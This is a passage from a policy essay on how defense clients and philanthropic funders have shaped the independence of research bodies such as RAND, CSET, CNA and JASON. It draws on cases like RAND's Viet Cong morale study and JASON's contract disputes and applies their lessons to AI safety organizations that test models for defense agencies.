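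Johns Hopkins University ran the Army's main analysis center, the Operations Research Office. The Army wanted the office's director, Ellis Johnson, removed, but the university refused. In 1961 they agreed to end the contract, and the Army set up a new body, the Research Analysis Corporation (RAC). A senior member of the old office joked that RAC stood for "Relax and Cooperate." The new body took over the office's staff, research program and leases, and everyone except Johnson kept their salary.

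After the B-70 dispute, RAND looked for other clients so that it would depend less on the Air Force. In 1961 it signed a contract with the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), which led it into social research in Vietnam. The contract thus helped create the conditions for RAND's best-known case of findings that suited the Air Force.

### The study of Viet Cong morale

In late 1963 Rowen set aside Pentagon money for a study of why people joined the Viet Cong, the communist-led insurgents of South Vietnam. RAND gave the work to Joseph Zasloff, a political scientist who had taught in Saigon. *Roundtable on Mai Elliott. RAND in Southeast Asia* (Martini, Brigham and colleagues, 2010) discusses Elliott's history of RAND's work on the war, including this study. RAND commissioned her book, and Elliott herself had interviewed prisoners for the study. She had to rely heavily on participants'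 memories, some of them forty years old, because a "file-clearing effort" had destroyed much of RAND's internal correspondence.

Zasloff and his colleague John Donnell went to Vietnam in 1964. Their first report drew mainly on interviews with 145 prisoners, defectors and suspects. They concluded that the core of the Viet Cong were committed men in their thirties who had lived through the war against the French and believed they were fighting for social justice and land for the peasants. They also found that American and South Vietnamese firepower was driving peasants to join. When they briefed the US commander's senior staff in December 1964, the officers insisted this could not be true. In Washington, Rowen told his colleague John McNaughton that the United States had signed up with "the side that's going to lose this war", and McNaughton agreed.

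RAND published the report in March 1965, the month the first American ground forces landed at Da Nang, and its warning changed nothing. The historians don't mention anyone cutting RAND's budget or telling it to change its conclusions, but some of its managers decided that it needed findings officials could act on. Guy Pauker, who headed many of its research projects, proposed using the interviews to learn what frightened the Viet Cong and made them vulnerable. Researchers who look for an enemy's weaknesses will usually find some, so changing the question made welcome answers more likely even before anyone reinterpreted the interviews.

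Leon Gouré took over the study in 1965. He was an expert on the Soviet Union, and his alarming reports on Soviet civil defense had already pleased the Air Force. After a quick trip to Vietnam in the fall of 1964, he had concluded that the Viet Cong feared American air power above all. He later reported that he could not find any Vietnamese who had joined the insurgency because of bombing or shelling. He believed that villagers blamed the Viet Cong for drawing the bombs, and that refugees were useful because their flight deprived the insurgents of people and food.

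RAND's research budget for Vietnam rose from $100,000 to $1 million almost overnight. The historian Robert Brigham writes in the roundtable that much of the new money came from the Air Force. The Defense Secretary's international security office and ARPA formally sponsored *Some findings of the Viet Cong motivation and morale study* (Gouré, Russo and Scott, 1966). Both accounts can be correct, since different agencies may have paid for different parts of RAND's Vietnam work. An organization that tracked only the sponsor named on a contract could miss the client with the strongest interest in the result.

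Gouré gained access as well as money. He regularly briefed McNamara, members of Congress and the press, and the White House adviser Walt Rostow used Gouré's work to write optimistic speeches for President Johnson. Gouré's findings supported what officials were already doing, whereas those of Zasloff and Donnell, who had briefed many of the same institutions, offered officials no alternative to escalation.

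Within a year or two, colleagues who had conducted or reviewed the interviews objected that Gouré was misreading them. Two of these critics, Anthony Russo and Douglas Scott, had co-written his 1966 report, and they thought he was choosing the data that fitted his own views. RAND brought in another analyst, Konrad Kellen, to reexamine the evidence. In September 1966 Kellen asked Gouré whether anyone could guarantee that villagers would not join the Viet Cong after being bombed, and whether tactics should be the only consideration in killing people. RAND then sent Gus Shubert to Saigon, where he found the staff demoralized and judged Gouré's methods shabby and his conclusions untrustworthy. Even General William Westmoreland, the US commander, found Gouré's optimism somewhat extreme.

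Gouré admitted flaws in the study's design in January 1967, and RAND removed him as head of the study that April. By then he had been briefing the government for about two years. He later returned to Vietnam for another RAND project and reported in a much less optimistic tone.

Later research supports Gouré's critics. Naked Capitalism's *More Bombs, More Shells, More Napalm* (2016) describes a statistical study based on how the Air Force chose where to bomb. A computer scored the security of South Vietnamese hamlets from 1 to 5, and planners saw only the score rounded to a whole number. Hamlets just below a rounding threshold were much like those just above it, but the Air Force was substantially more likely to bomb them. The bombing led more people to take part in Viet Cong activities and increased attacks on troops and civilians. The scores came after Gouré's first interviews, so the study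 does not directly test what prisoners told him, but it is strong evidence against his advice.

Gouré reached his conclusion before the Air Force's money arrived, and he seems to have believed it. The Air Force chose an analyst whose sincere views suited it and made him much more important, which is harder to guard against than bribery because no individual has to act dishonestly. The evidence also left room for interpretation. The interviewees were captives and defectors, many interviews were translated into English through French, and some staff thought the answers varied so much that they could support any argument. Evaluations of AI models leave similar room, since the testers choose the tasks, how hard to push the model and what failure rate to call acceptable.

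In her reply to reviewers, Elliott disputes the idea that funding decided what RAND's researchers thought, and says RAND often told officials things about Vietnam that they did not want to hear. Gerald Hickey, an expert on the peoples of Vietnam's central highlands, offended powerful people at the Pentagon with a critical report in 1962, yet stayed on RAND's payroll in Vietnam longer than any other researcher. This is a fair defense of the researchers' freedom to work, but not all their work circulated equally freely. In 1966 David Mozingo wrote a paper that anticipated Hanoi's ability to launch an offensive in the South, and its reviewers held it up until after the Tet offensive of 1968 had proved him right. When Stephen Hosmer wrote a report predicting massacres after an American withdrawal, the Pentagon declassified it within a month and gave it to the press.

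RAND researchers who dissented publicly met resistance from their own colleagues. In October 1969, six of them published a letter calling for a unilateral withdrawal from Vietnam. Many at RAND replied that they owed the government the loyalty a lawyer owes a client, and that the letter endangered Air Force funding. Martini and colleagues report that the signers had done considerably more work on Vietnam than the four researchers who signed a letter against them. The staff who knew the subject best were therefore under pressure from their colleagues, partly because of concern for the budget.

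### Independence or desertion

In 1963 RAND employed about 1,100 people, of whom perhaps 900 did Air Force work. By 1973 it employed about 1,000, of whom only about 400 did, so the Air Force's share of the staff had fallen from roughly 82 percent to 40 percent. RAND shrank by less than a tenth over the decade because the number of staff working for other clients tripled, from about 200 to about 600.

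These figures can be read as a gain in independence. The Air Force could have ended RAND as it then existed by withdrawing its funding in 1963, while ten years later it could have forced a painful reduction. But according to the Office of Technology Assessment, 46 percent of RAND's professional working hours in 1975 went to nondefense projects, so a little over half still went to defense. Much of RAND's new independence was from the Air Force, and it still relied heavily on the Department of Defense.

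The Air Force saw the same change as desertion. It had regarded RAND as its lawyer, and thought RAND had compromised that relationship by working extensively for the Secretary of Defense and others. The Air Force also had a practical reason to object, because it disagreed with the Secretary's civilian analysts about which weapons to buy, and RAND now advised both. RAND's official history of its first 25 years records the Air Force's view that RAND was not responsive to the service's needs.

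Both readings are right, because a client values an adviser partly for its loyalty, and an adviser with other clients can offer less of it. The new clients also made their own demands. RAND's move into other fields could itself count as mission drift under the definition used here, since its purpose was to improve air power. An AI safety organization that replaced one defense client with six commercial ones would be harder for any one client to punish, but it would not necessarily do more to reduce harm from AI.

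Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, left RAND and in 1961 founded the Hudson Institute, a rival research organization. He said in interviews that RAND was losing its vitality and becoming a captive of its client. He said RAND had become the "loyal opposition" and he was the "disloyal opposition". Kahn had an interest in criticizing a competitor, and his own institute was for a time one of the federal government's research centers.

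RAND's opposition to the B-70, the Air Force's favorite bomber, is compatible with Kahn's charge. A loyal opposition argues about policy but accepts the government's right to govern, and RAND likewise shared the Air Force's larger aim of preparing for nuclear war. Kahn's charge is most useful as a warning about this kind of disagreement. An AI safety organization might regularly tell an agency that one model is not ready and recommend another, but never ask whether any model should do the job. A count of its critical reports would then overstate its independence.

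### The Army drops its centers

The Army went further than the Air Force and stopped supporting three of its research centers. By September 1972 it sponsored no federal research center.

The Center for Research in Social Systems (CRESS) studied social questions and guerrilla warfare at American University in Washington. In the late 1960s, students protested against it and professors turned hostile, while Army budget cuts forced it to reduce its staff severely. The Army eventually shut it down. The Human Resources Research Office (HumRRO), which George Washington University had run since 1951, employed psychologists to study training and how people work with machines. It lost its Army sponsorship and became a private company. The Army also decided to stop supporting RAC, the successor to Ellis Johnson's office, as a federal center. It offered jobs to part of the staff, but RAC chose to sell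 itself to General Research Corporation, a private firm. In January 1973 the Army formed its own Concepts Analysis Agency to do much of the same work.

The Office of Technology Assessment infers from this last step that the Army no longer cared whether its advisers were independent. It does not describe the closures as punishment for particular findings, and tighter budgets and hostility on campus also contributed. The Army had created RAC to be easier to work with than its predecessor, yet dropped it after about eleven years. Cooperation may please a client for a time, but it gives the client no reason to keep paying once it can do the work itself. Defense agencies building their own AI testing teams could likewise stop needing an outside evaluator.

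### How long the money lasts

How much a client can threaten an organization depends on how long the organization could last without it. Suppose an organization spends B dollars a year and its income just covers this. A client that supplies a share s of the income leaves without notice. The organization has reserves of R dollars and can save c dollars a year at once. It can then keep going for this many months:

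12 × R / (sB − c)

If the savings equal the lost income, the organization can continue indefinitely at its smaller size. The table's hypothetical figures describe an organization that spends $10 million a year and makes no cuts.

| Client's share of income (hypothetical) | Yearly gap | Months with $2.5 million in reserve | Months with $5 million | Months with $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | $8 million | 3.8 | 7.5 | 15 |
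| 40 percent | $4 million | 7.5 | 15 | 30 |
| 20 percent | $2 million | 15 | 30 | 60 |

Halving the client's share of income doubles how long the reserve lasts after the client leaves, just as doubling the reserve would. A smaller share also makes spending cuts more effective. If the client supplied 80 percent of income, immediately saving $2 million a year makes a $5 million reserve last 10 months instead of 7.5. If the client supplied 20 percent, the same savings cover all the lost income.

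The organization's reserves need to last until it finds new money. If that took 18 months, the organization that gets 40 percent of its income from one client would need $6 million in reserve. These estimates are somewhat optimistic, because good staff start to leave when they see the money running out. A 1976 Defense Department review found that abrupt cuts to the research centers, especially late in the financial year, had caused layoffs, damaged morale and made it harder to keep able people.

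AI safety organizations could plausibly hold reserves of this size. In 2024, CAIS took in about $3 million more than its operating budget, enough to cover five months of spending if it saved all of it. If CAIS lost a defense client that supplied 40 percent of its income, the same money would replace that income for a little over a year.

Saving is harder on defense contracts, which often pay only the cost of the work. To build up capital, some of the federal research centers charged the government a fee on top of their costs. Defense purchasing rules explicitly allowed these fees, but critics attacked them as improper for a nonprofit. An organization that plans to build a reserve from a defense contract should agree on the fee before it signs, while it can still refuse the contract.

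### What a cap or a reserve would have changed at RAND

Congress did cap the research centers' funding, but it did so to limit government spending, and any effect on their independence was incidental. Worried by the centers' growth, it set a ceiling in 1964 on the total money they could receive, and enforced it from 1967. The ceiling didn't keep up with inflation, so the centers had to reduce staff or find other work. Those that had already diversified fared well, though critics accused them of poaching other organizations' business.

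An organization could try to protect its independence by capping any one client's share of its income. If RAND had refused to let the Air Force exceed half, the 1961 cut would have threatened at most a quarter of its income. But the cap would also have made RAND much smaller and probably less useful. With only 200 people on other work in 1963, it could have assigned no more than 200 to the Air Force, for a total of 400 instead of 1,100. By 1973 it could have met the same limit without dismissing anyone. A cap is easiest to adopt before a large contract arrives, when no jobs depend on exceeding it.

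A reserve would have made less visible difference in 1961, since the Defense Department restored the money quickly. To use hypothetical figures, if the Air Force had supplied 80 percent of RAND's income, a lasting cut of half that money would have left a gap of 40 percent. A reserve equal to six months' spending could have covered the gap for 15 months. RAND's managers might then have been less nervous about the next unwelcome study, although a reserve has this effect only if the staff believe the board would spend it to defend a finding.

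Neither an income cap nor a reserve would have stopped Gouré. The Vietnam budget of $1 million was small beside the roughly $14 million that RAND had received before the 1961 cut, so a cap on the Air Force's share of total income would hardly have constrained it. A reserve protects an organization that loses money, but here the client was offering more. RAND would have needed a rule that people outside a project must check its findings before those findings could justify a tenfold expansion. Kellen and Shubert did check the findings, but only after the expansion. Published critiques like those of the Health Effects Institute would have shown officials the objections from the start.

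The Army's centers would have gained more from a reserve. RAC could have used one to look for other clients before it had to sell, and CRESS could have dismissed its staff more slowly. But money alone would not have replaced the Army's data or its interest in the results, and a reserve only delays closure for an organization whose skills no other client wants. HumRRO's knowledge of training probably had other buyers, which would help explain why it survived under its own name. AI safety organizations are in a better position than RAC because companies and civilian governments also want to know how models fail. But much of their research has no buyer, so an organization that wants to keep a defense client below half of its income usually has to ask donors for the rest.

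## Philanthropic funding as a second source of money and influence

Foundations can pay for research that no defense client would order, and can keep an organization open after it offends a client. But a foundation that supplies most of an organization's income can also threaten it, as the Air Force threatened RAND over the B-70. In AI policy, this worry is mostly about Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has supported AI research at RAND and paid to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had earlier run IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research organization, and became RAND's president in 2022.

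### Gifts at the president's discretion

Open Philanthropy began giving to RAND the year after Matheny arrived. *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, a page from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, records $5.5 million in April 2023 for a technology policy training program and a research fund. The largest gift was $10.5 million that October, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Good Ventures recorded another $2.5 million for the training program and the fund in April 2024. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million, apparently in July, and Good Ventures lists $6 million in August for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Good Ventures also reports $2.5 million in May 2025 for several programs, including a new center on China. The six gifts total $32 million.

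Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend all six gifts. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, money given on those terms should distort the staff's work less than a fee for each report. The funder mainly had to decide whom to trust, and it cited Matheny's record at IARPA, CSET and the White House. That gives RAND a good deal of freedom while Matheny is there, but a president with other interests might not get the next gift.

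Donors could not replace RAND's defense clients, but they give its AI center some protection from those clients. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million for the financial year that ended in September 2025. About $185 million of that came from the Air Force, the Army and other national security agencies, compared with $59.2 million in contributions and $32.2 million from foundations. RAND says that donors support much of the research at its Center on AI, Security, and Technology and that the center starts much of it independently. That research includes work on the security of advanced models and, with METR, on the risk that AI helps people misuse biology.

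The center may instead depend heavily on a few donors. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* report that contributions rose from $32.7 million in 2024 to $96.7 million in 2025. Part of the increase is money for later years, because accountants count an unconditional pledge in full when the donor makes it. At the end of the 2025 financial year, one donor owed roughly $35 million, about 68 percent of the gifts RAND had yet to receive. The accounts do not identify this donor or the programs the money is for.

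### The dispute over Biden's executive order

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Its fourth section required developers of the most capable models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, particularly for this section. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, recounts the reporting in a committee letter to Matheny (2024). According to Cruz, Matheny had openly acknowledged that RAND helped with the drafting, while a RAND spokesperson said it gave initial recommendations for some provisions.

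House members were also uneasy. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023) announced a letter from leaders of both parties to NIST, the standards agency that was setting up the government's AI Safety Institute. *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (DailyAI, 2023) linked their concern to RAND's research.

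Cruz went further in September 2024, giving RAND two weeks to explain its role in the order, identify everyone who had worked on it, and name any staff whose work at RAND was paid for by another organization. In his letter, he noted the $16 million that Open Philanthropy gave RAND in 2023 and Matheny's seat on the trust that oversees Anthropic. He argued that the order would protect established AI companies and that it included all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress in September 2023, the month before Biden signed it.

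Those six recommendations are good evidence that RAND influenced the order, but much weaker evidence that Open Philanthropy influenced RAND. Cruz did not show that RAND would have given different advice without the money. The first gift came only five months before the testimony, and a funder may pick people who already agree with it. Much of the letter is about social media censorship, which has little to do with the gifts.

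RAND generally answers such charges by saying that its research is free of commercial, partisan and ideological bias, whoever sponsors it. But it also says that "client and grantmaker requests" largely drive its research topics. Both statements can be true if sponsors choose the questions but researchers answer them independently. RAND's Vietnam work is a reason not to be very reassured by this arrangement, because changing the question there made welcome answers more likely.

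President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the funding continued. Open Philanthropy made its next gift that May, and RAND's list of funders, updated in October 2026, includes Coefficient Giving.

### A security center with a safety-minded founder

Open Philanthropy had more control over what CSET would be, because the center did not exist until Open Philanthropy funded it. The founding grant, made in 2019, was $55 million over five years, and Georgetown University said it would create the largest American center on AI and policy. In explaining the grant, Open Philanthropy argued that national security policymakers often focus too much on technological superiority. It worried that pursuing superiority single-mindedly would make accidents and arms races more likely.

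Open Philanthropy tried to reach those policymakers by backing people they already trusted. CSET's founding team included William Hannas, formerly the CIA's lead analyst of Chinese science; Michael Sulmeyer, who had planned cyber policy at the Pentagon; and Jamie Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court. Its director of strategy, Helen Toner, came from Open Philanthropy. Such a team can raise concerns about accidents with the agencies, but it can also steer CSET toward the agencies' priorities.

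Dewey Murdick, Matheny's successor, defended the arrangement in an interview with Schneider, in *CSET*. He said the center took no government or corporate money, and that a "firewall" kept its funders from editing its work or reviewing whom it hired. But he said that engaging decision-makers and training future ones was "very much under the directive of our funders". Open Philanthropy thus set the center's general purpose but, by his account, did not interfere in individual reports.

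Murdick gave a good reason to keep defense clients from paying for such analysis. Before a Pentagon program starts, its manager welcomes reports on foreign threats. Once it is under way, a report that the product will not work against those threats means a delay and a missed promotion for the manager, who then sees the analyst as an enemy. Foundation money lets CSET publish that report and still pay its staff. It also let Saif Khan spend several years studying the machines that make computer chips before most policymakers cared about them.

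Schneider replied that any firewall works differently "when there's only one person writing the check". He conceded that the usual alternative, raising many checks of $100,000 to $500,000, makes it hard for a think tank to fund unusual work.

The main dispute is about people from CSET working in government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny, while serving in the Biden White House, brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET under a law that lets agencies borrow experts. Buchanan then helped design limits on advanced chip exports to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep export controls. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. Cruz argued in 2024 that such arrangements let AI staff shape policy for the benefit of their organizations' funders.

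Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and reported only to the president and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month, so the foundation did not end up paying a White House adviser. Open Philanthropy had also chosen CSET's subject two years before Anthropic's first funding round. The critics have shown that people with common backers and similar views gained influence together, but not that Moskovitz or his foundation asked for a particular policy.

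### How a foundation's influence differs from an agency's

A defense agency can influence an organization by withholding data, clearances or the next contract, and the organization usually notices within a year. Open Philanthropy has influenced the field more slowly, by deciding which subjects to fund and helping people enter it. It was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). It also supported the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed AI staff in agencies and at think tanks including RAND. Matheny sat on Horizon's board. By 2021, former CSET staff were working at the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress.

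One foundation was therefore paying some of the people who wrote AI policy research and some of the people who read it. It could influence them without giving instructions. A young researcher could see which subjects led to a job, and someone who thought the whole approach mistaken would have had fewer places to work. This influence is harder to resist than a threat to cut a budget because nobody experiences it as pressure.

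A foundation can also refuse to renew a grant. Open Philanthropy warned at the start that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left. When he left for the White House, it increased its grant by $42 million, taking the center's total funding for 2019 to 2025 above $100 million. This is some evidence that the center did not depend on Matheny's relationship with the funder, though it does not show how the funder would have responded to a report it disliked.

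### Can a funder with the same mission cause drift?

A funder that shares an organization's mission has no reason to pay for work outside it, so its money is unlikely to cause the crudest forms of mission drift. Open Philanthropy, for example, had no weapon to sell to RAND's readers, and its gifts probably increased the amount of safety research there.

But people who share a mission still disagree about what serves it. Limits on chip exports might reduce the danger from AI by slowing a rival, or increase it by intensifying an arms race. If one foundation supplies nearly all the money, the organization can adopt the foundation's view on that question without anyone having to argue for it. Outsiders can then learn little from the funder's satisfaction, just as they could learn little from the satisfaction of both principals in Guston's theory.

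CSET's recent work is a mild example. CSET's *Outpaced*, from August 2026, recommends ways to get American technology to soldiers securely and more quickly. In September, the center advertised for a *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead* to direct research on how the United States, its allies and its competitors can use AI effectively for national security. Both fit CSET's stated mission of giving decision-makers data-driven analysis, but they fit less comfortably with its first funder's complaint about technological superiority. Two documents cannot establish a trend, but they suggest that a safety-minded founder does not keep a center's agenda on safety.

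The funder's own interests can also change. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. This removed most of his personal gain, but the charity can give away more when Anthropic does well. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this problem may spread. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. If a safety organization tests one of these companies' models for the Pentagon, its donors and its client may both prefer a favorable result, in which case philanthropic funding would not offset the client's influence.

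### What donors and organizations disclose

To judge whether a foundation has this kind of influence over an organization, an outsider needs to know who the donors are, how much each gives, what restrictions come with the money, and what rights the donors have over drafts and hiring. RAND and CSET publish only part of this information.

| Disclosure | RAND | CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Donors' names | Yes, from $100,000 | Yes, from $2,500, with two anonymous entries |
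| Amount from each donor | No | Broad bands, with no dates |
| Restrictions | Sorts some gifts into "unrestricted" and "directed" | No |
| Rights over drafts and hiring | General promise of unbiased research | General promise of independence |

RAND's list also omits some donors' names. Several entries are donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which a donor recommends grants. RAND names Coefficient Giving as the adviser behind one of them, but for others it gives only the charity's name.

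CSET's *Funding Policy* lists donors in bands too wide to show what share of the money came from Open Philanthropy, the only donor in the top band, "$10,000,000+". If the list covers every gift since 2019, the other donors, named and anonymous, gave between about $8 million and $66 million in total, so Open Philanthropy's share could be as low as 13 percent or well above 90. The *Washington Examiner* puts Open Philanthropy's grants at $97 million, which matches the founding grant plus the later increase and narrows the range to roughly 60 to 92 percent.

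CSET has evidently dropped Murdick's rule against government and corporate money. It said in its 2023 annual report that it would diversify its funding, and its donor list now includes the government's National Science Foundation, the defense contractor Leidos, Scale AI, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. Most of these gifts are small, and Nvidia's is under $15,000, but Nvidia sells the chips whose export CSET studies. By reducing its dependence on one foundation, CSET has taken on donors with a more direct interest in its findings.

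The fullest disclosure about RAND came from its funder, Open Philanthropy, which published the amount, date and purpose of its gifts and even its doubts about founding CSET. Cruz cited its grant pages in his letter. But those pages did not show that RAND staff had drafted parts of an executive order. A reporter uncovered that, and the *Examiner* needed a public records request to learn how the White House had hired Buchanan. An organization that wants outsiders to trust its independence would have to disclose which staff it lends to government and what they draft for officials, as well as who its donors are. The Frontier Security Institute, which promises editorial review of everything its fellows publish under its name, could start by saying whether CAIS, which pays for the work, takes any part in that review.

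## Who chooses the questions, the staff and what is published

A funder that dislikes an organization's answers can order a different study, insist on different people or keep the report to itself, so it seldom needs to alter what a report says. An organization may be well protected against one of these moves but not another. JASON, a group of academics who advise the US government on defense science, picks its own members and once gave up a major contract to keep doing so, but the agencies it advises decide whether outsiders may read most of what it writes.

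### A reserved share of the budget

An organization can lose control of which questions it studies, even if its client doesn't want that control, because urgent requests leave no time for anything else. After the Second World War, the Navy's operations researchers, who used mathematics to improve military tactics, planned to spend their first year of peace writing up their methods, but according to the Office of Technology Assessment, they received more new assignments than they could handle. When the Air Force set up RAND, it wanted the organization far from Washington so that routine requests would not interrupt its research.

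An organization that insists on its own questions can lose work. RAND was studying air defense in 1948, but the Air Force concluded that the research RAND was willing and able to do would not meet its needs or its schedule. The Air Force then joined the Army and Navy in asking MIT to set up what became Lincoln Laboratory, while RAND continued with background analysis. At the Army's Operations Research Office, many researchers wanted to explore every aspect of warfare, while the Army mostly wanted help with logistics and supply. That disagreement began a long quarrel, which ended when the Army dropped the office in 1961.

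The Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), which the Navy formed in 1962 by merging several research groups, had a more formal protection. An outside institution managed the center under a Navy contract. The University of Rochester took over this role in 1967 on condition that 23 percent of the budget go to research the center chose itself and 5 percent to research at the university, which left the Navy in charge of at most 72 percent. At the center's 1962 size of 121 scientists and a budget of just over $4 million, 23 percent would pay for about 28 scientists, or roughly $950,000 of work a year, enough for a serious research program.

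Rochester managed the center until 1983. It is unclear whether the reserved shares lasted that long or which studies they paid for, because CNA's own history does not mention them in its chapters on those years. The center's work ranged widely during this time. It advised the presidential commission whose 1970 report led to the end of the draft, then spent years studying how the armed forces could recruit volunteers.

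During the Rochester years, James McConnell and his colleagues studied Soviet naval journals and concluded that the Soviet navy would stay close to home and guard its missile submarines. The US Navy had expected it to attack shipping across the open oceans, as German submarines had done, and one admiral reportedly mocked the team's conclusion. Intercepted communications later confirmed it, and it became a foundation of American naval strategy in the 1980s.

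The best argument for reserving money is that a client is unlikely to order a study whose premise it finds absurd. However, CNA does not say who asked for McConnell's work or which budget funded it. The Navy also asked for some unfamiliar research itself. In 1970 its intelligence chief had CNA start analyzing how the Soviet navy fought, a subject with no tradition of such research. By the end of the year, eight civilian scientists and eight naval officers were working on it.

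The obvious weakness of the reserved share was that it depended on who managed the center. Rochester could set conditions because it did not need the contract, but demonstrations against the center on its campus also gave it a reason to leave. In 1983 the Navy chose the Hudson Institute from several competing institutions to manage the center, and an institution bidding against others is in a poor position to make demands. The Navy and the center had adopted outside management partly to protect the center's independence, but by 1983 the center's leaders had come to see it as a source of instability. In 1990 the center became an independent nonprofit with its own board.

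An AI safety organization could ask for the same kind of share in a testing contract, to look for failures the client had not asked about. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, this would help because staff would not have to choose between the client's tasks and their own during those hours. But the client would still decide whether to renew the contract, which could discourage researchers from using its money to pursue unwelcome questions.

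### Project Camelot

Freedom to design a study helps little if people object to the sponsor's basic question. The Army's Special Operations Research Office, founded at American University in 1957 to study guerrilla warfare, learned this from Project Camelot. The office, which later changed its name before the Army closed it, began planning the project in 1964. Camelot was meant to produce a model of how societies slide into internal war and what governments could do to prevent it. The Army was ready to spend up to $6 million on it over three or four years, a huge sum for social science at the time.

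The project was unclassified, and university social scientists helped design it. But the Army wanted to know how to help friendly governments against insurgents, so the research started from the premise that revolution was a problem to prevent. Someone living under one of those governments might instead have asked whether revolution was justified.

Chile was not among the countries that Camelot's planners meant to study, but in the spring of 1965 Hugo Nutini, an anthropologist at the University of Pittsburgh, approached academics there about the project and concealed the Army's role. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist teaching in Santiago, had already turned down an invitation to take part, and he showed Chilean colleagues the letter, which named the sponsor. Newspapers and legislators denounced the project as spying, and the landing of US Marines in the Dominican Republic that April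 made the charge easy to believe.

Nobody had told the American ambassador about the project, and he protested to Washington. Defense Secretary McNamara canceled it in July 1965, before the main research had begun. In August President Johnson gave the State Department the power to block government-sponsored research abroad that would harm foreign relations, so the Army lost some control over what it could study.

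Nutini's dishonesty made the scandal worse, but honesty would not have saved the project, because Galtung knew who was paying and refused for that reason. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the research was relevant to the Army and might have met scientific standards, but the people it was about did not consider it legitimate. Neither open publication nor a reserved share of the budget would have changed that, because the dispute was about the work the Army had ordered.

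A defense agency might ask an AI safety organization how to make soldiers trust an AI system that recommends targets. Even if the researchers had complete freedom over the experiments and the results, they would be working from the assumption that soldiers should trust the system. It would be better to ask when soldiers should trust it and when they should ignore it. The organization therefore needs to be able to negotiate the question before it starts work, and to decline the project if the agency will not change the question.

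JASON has had this ability for most of its history. Agencies bring it questions, but its leaders discuss with each agency what the study should be. In *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011), the group's incoming head, Gerald Joyce, said he would tell agencies that JASON could not usefully do social science studies and did not advise on policy. At the time, JASON had more requests than it could accept, so it lost little by turning one down.

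### JASON refuses three members

About 20 physicists founded JASON in January 1960. Members spend about six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California, working on technical problems for government agencies. The group's own leaders invite new members, who can stay as long as they like unless those leaders ask them to leave. A 2002 press report, reposted by Information Security News, lists the requirements as significant research, a tenured post at a research university and a willingness to commit to the long summer session. Members also need security clearances, which gives the government an important power over membership.

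Late in 2001 the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, which had held JASON's contract for many years, told the group to admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. JASON refused, judging that they did not meet its standards, and DARPA canceled the contract. According to Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002), an agency spokesperson said the group had too many physicists and could not adjust to the world after the Cold War. Several members thought DARPA really wanted some control over JASON's agenda.

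DARPA had a point about the physicists. In 2011 they still made up half of JASON, and only a tenth of the members were women. People who choose their own successors may well choose people like themselves. But JASON had begun adding biologists in the 1990s and had taught physicists to sequence DNA, so it could evidently change without a sponsor picking individuals. In 2011 Joyce planned to ask agencies what expertise they needed most. This is a sensible compromise, because the client can say that it needs a computer scientist while the organization decides which one to invite.

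The refusal put much more at risk than DARPA's own payments, because other agencies' money also reached JASON through DARPA's contract. Nautilus Institute's *Essentially Annihilated* puts DARPA's payments at $1.5 million a year and those from the Energy Department and other agencies at $2.25 million. On those figures, losing DARPA's 40 percent share alone would have been painful but survivable, whereas losing the contract would have cut off nearly all of JASON's income. An AI safety organization that works for several agencies should check whether their payments all pass through one office.

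JASON survived because other people in government wanted it. Representative Rush Holt asked the House committees responsible for defense to restore its funding, and the Defense Secretary's office asked the Pentagon's research and engineering office, which oversaw DARPA, whether JASON was worth keeping. *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (Physics Today, 2002) reported that the research and engineering office signed a $3.3 million contract with the group on May 10. JASON had kept its rule on membership, but it went through several months of uncertainty and lost its oldest client, DARPA, which had still not come back nine years later.

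### The Pentagon drops the contract in 2019

In 2019 the research and engineering office that had rescued JASON in 2002 nearly closed it. According to an official quoted in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019), the nonprofit MITRE held a five-year umbrella contract to run JASON, and any government agency could order a study under it. The Pentagon had asked for bids on a new contract and was due to announce the winner in mid-March. Instead, on March 28, three days before the old contract expired, it canceled the bidding and offered to pay for a single study.

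The Pentagon refused to explain why. There is no evidence that it was punishing JASON for a particular finding, so the episode mainly tests whether the group could survive losing its host again. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, stepped in because it had JASON studies under way. It awarded a $5 million contract that June and later extended it by up to a year, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year*.

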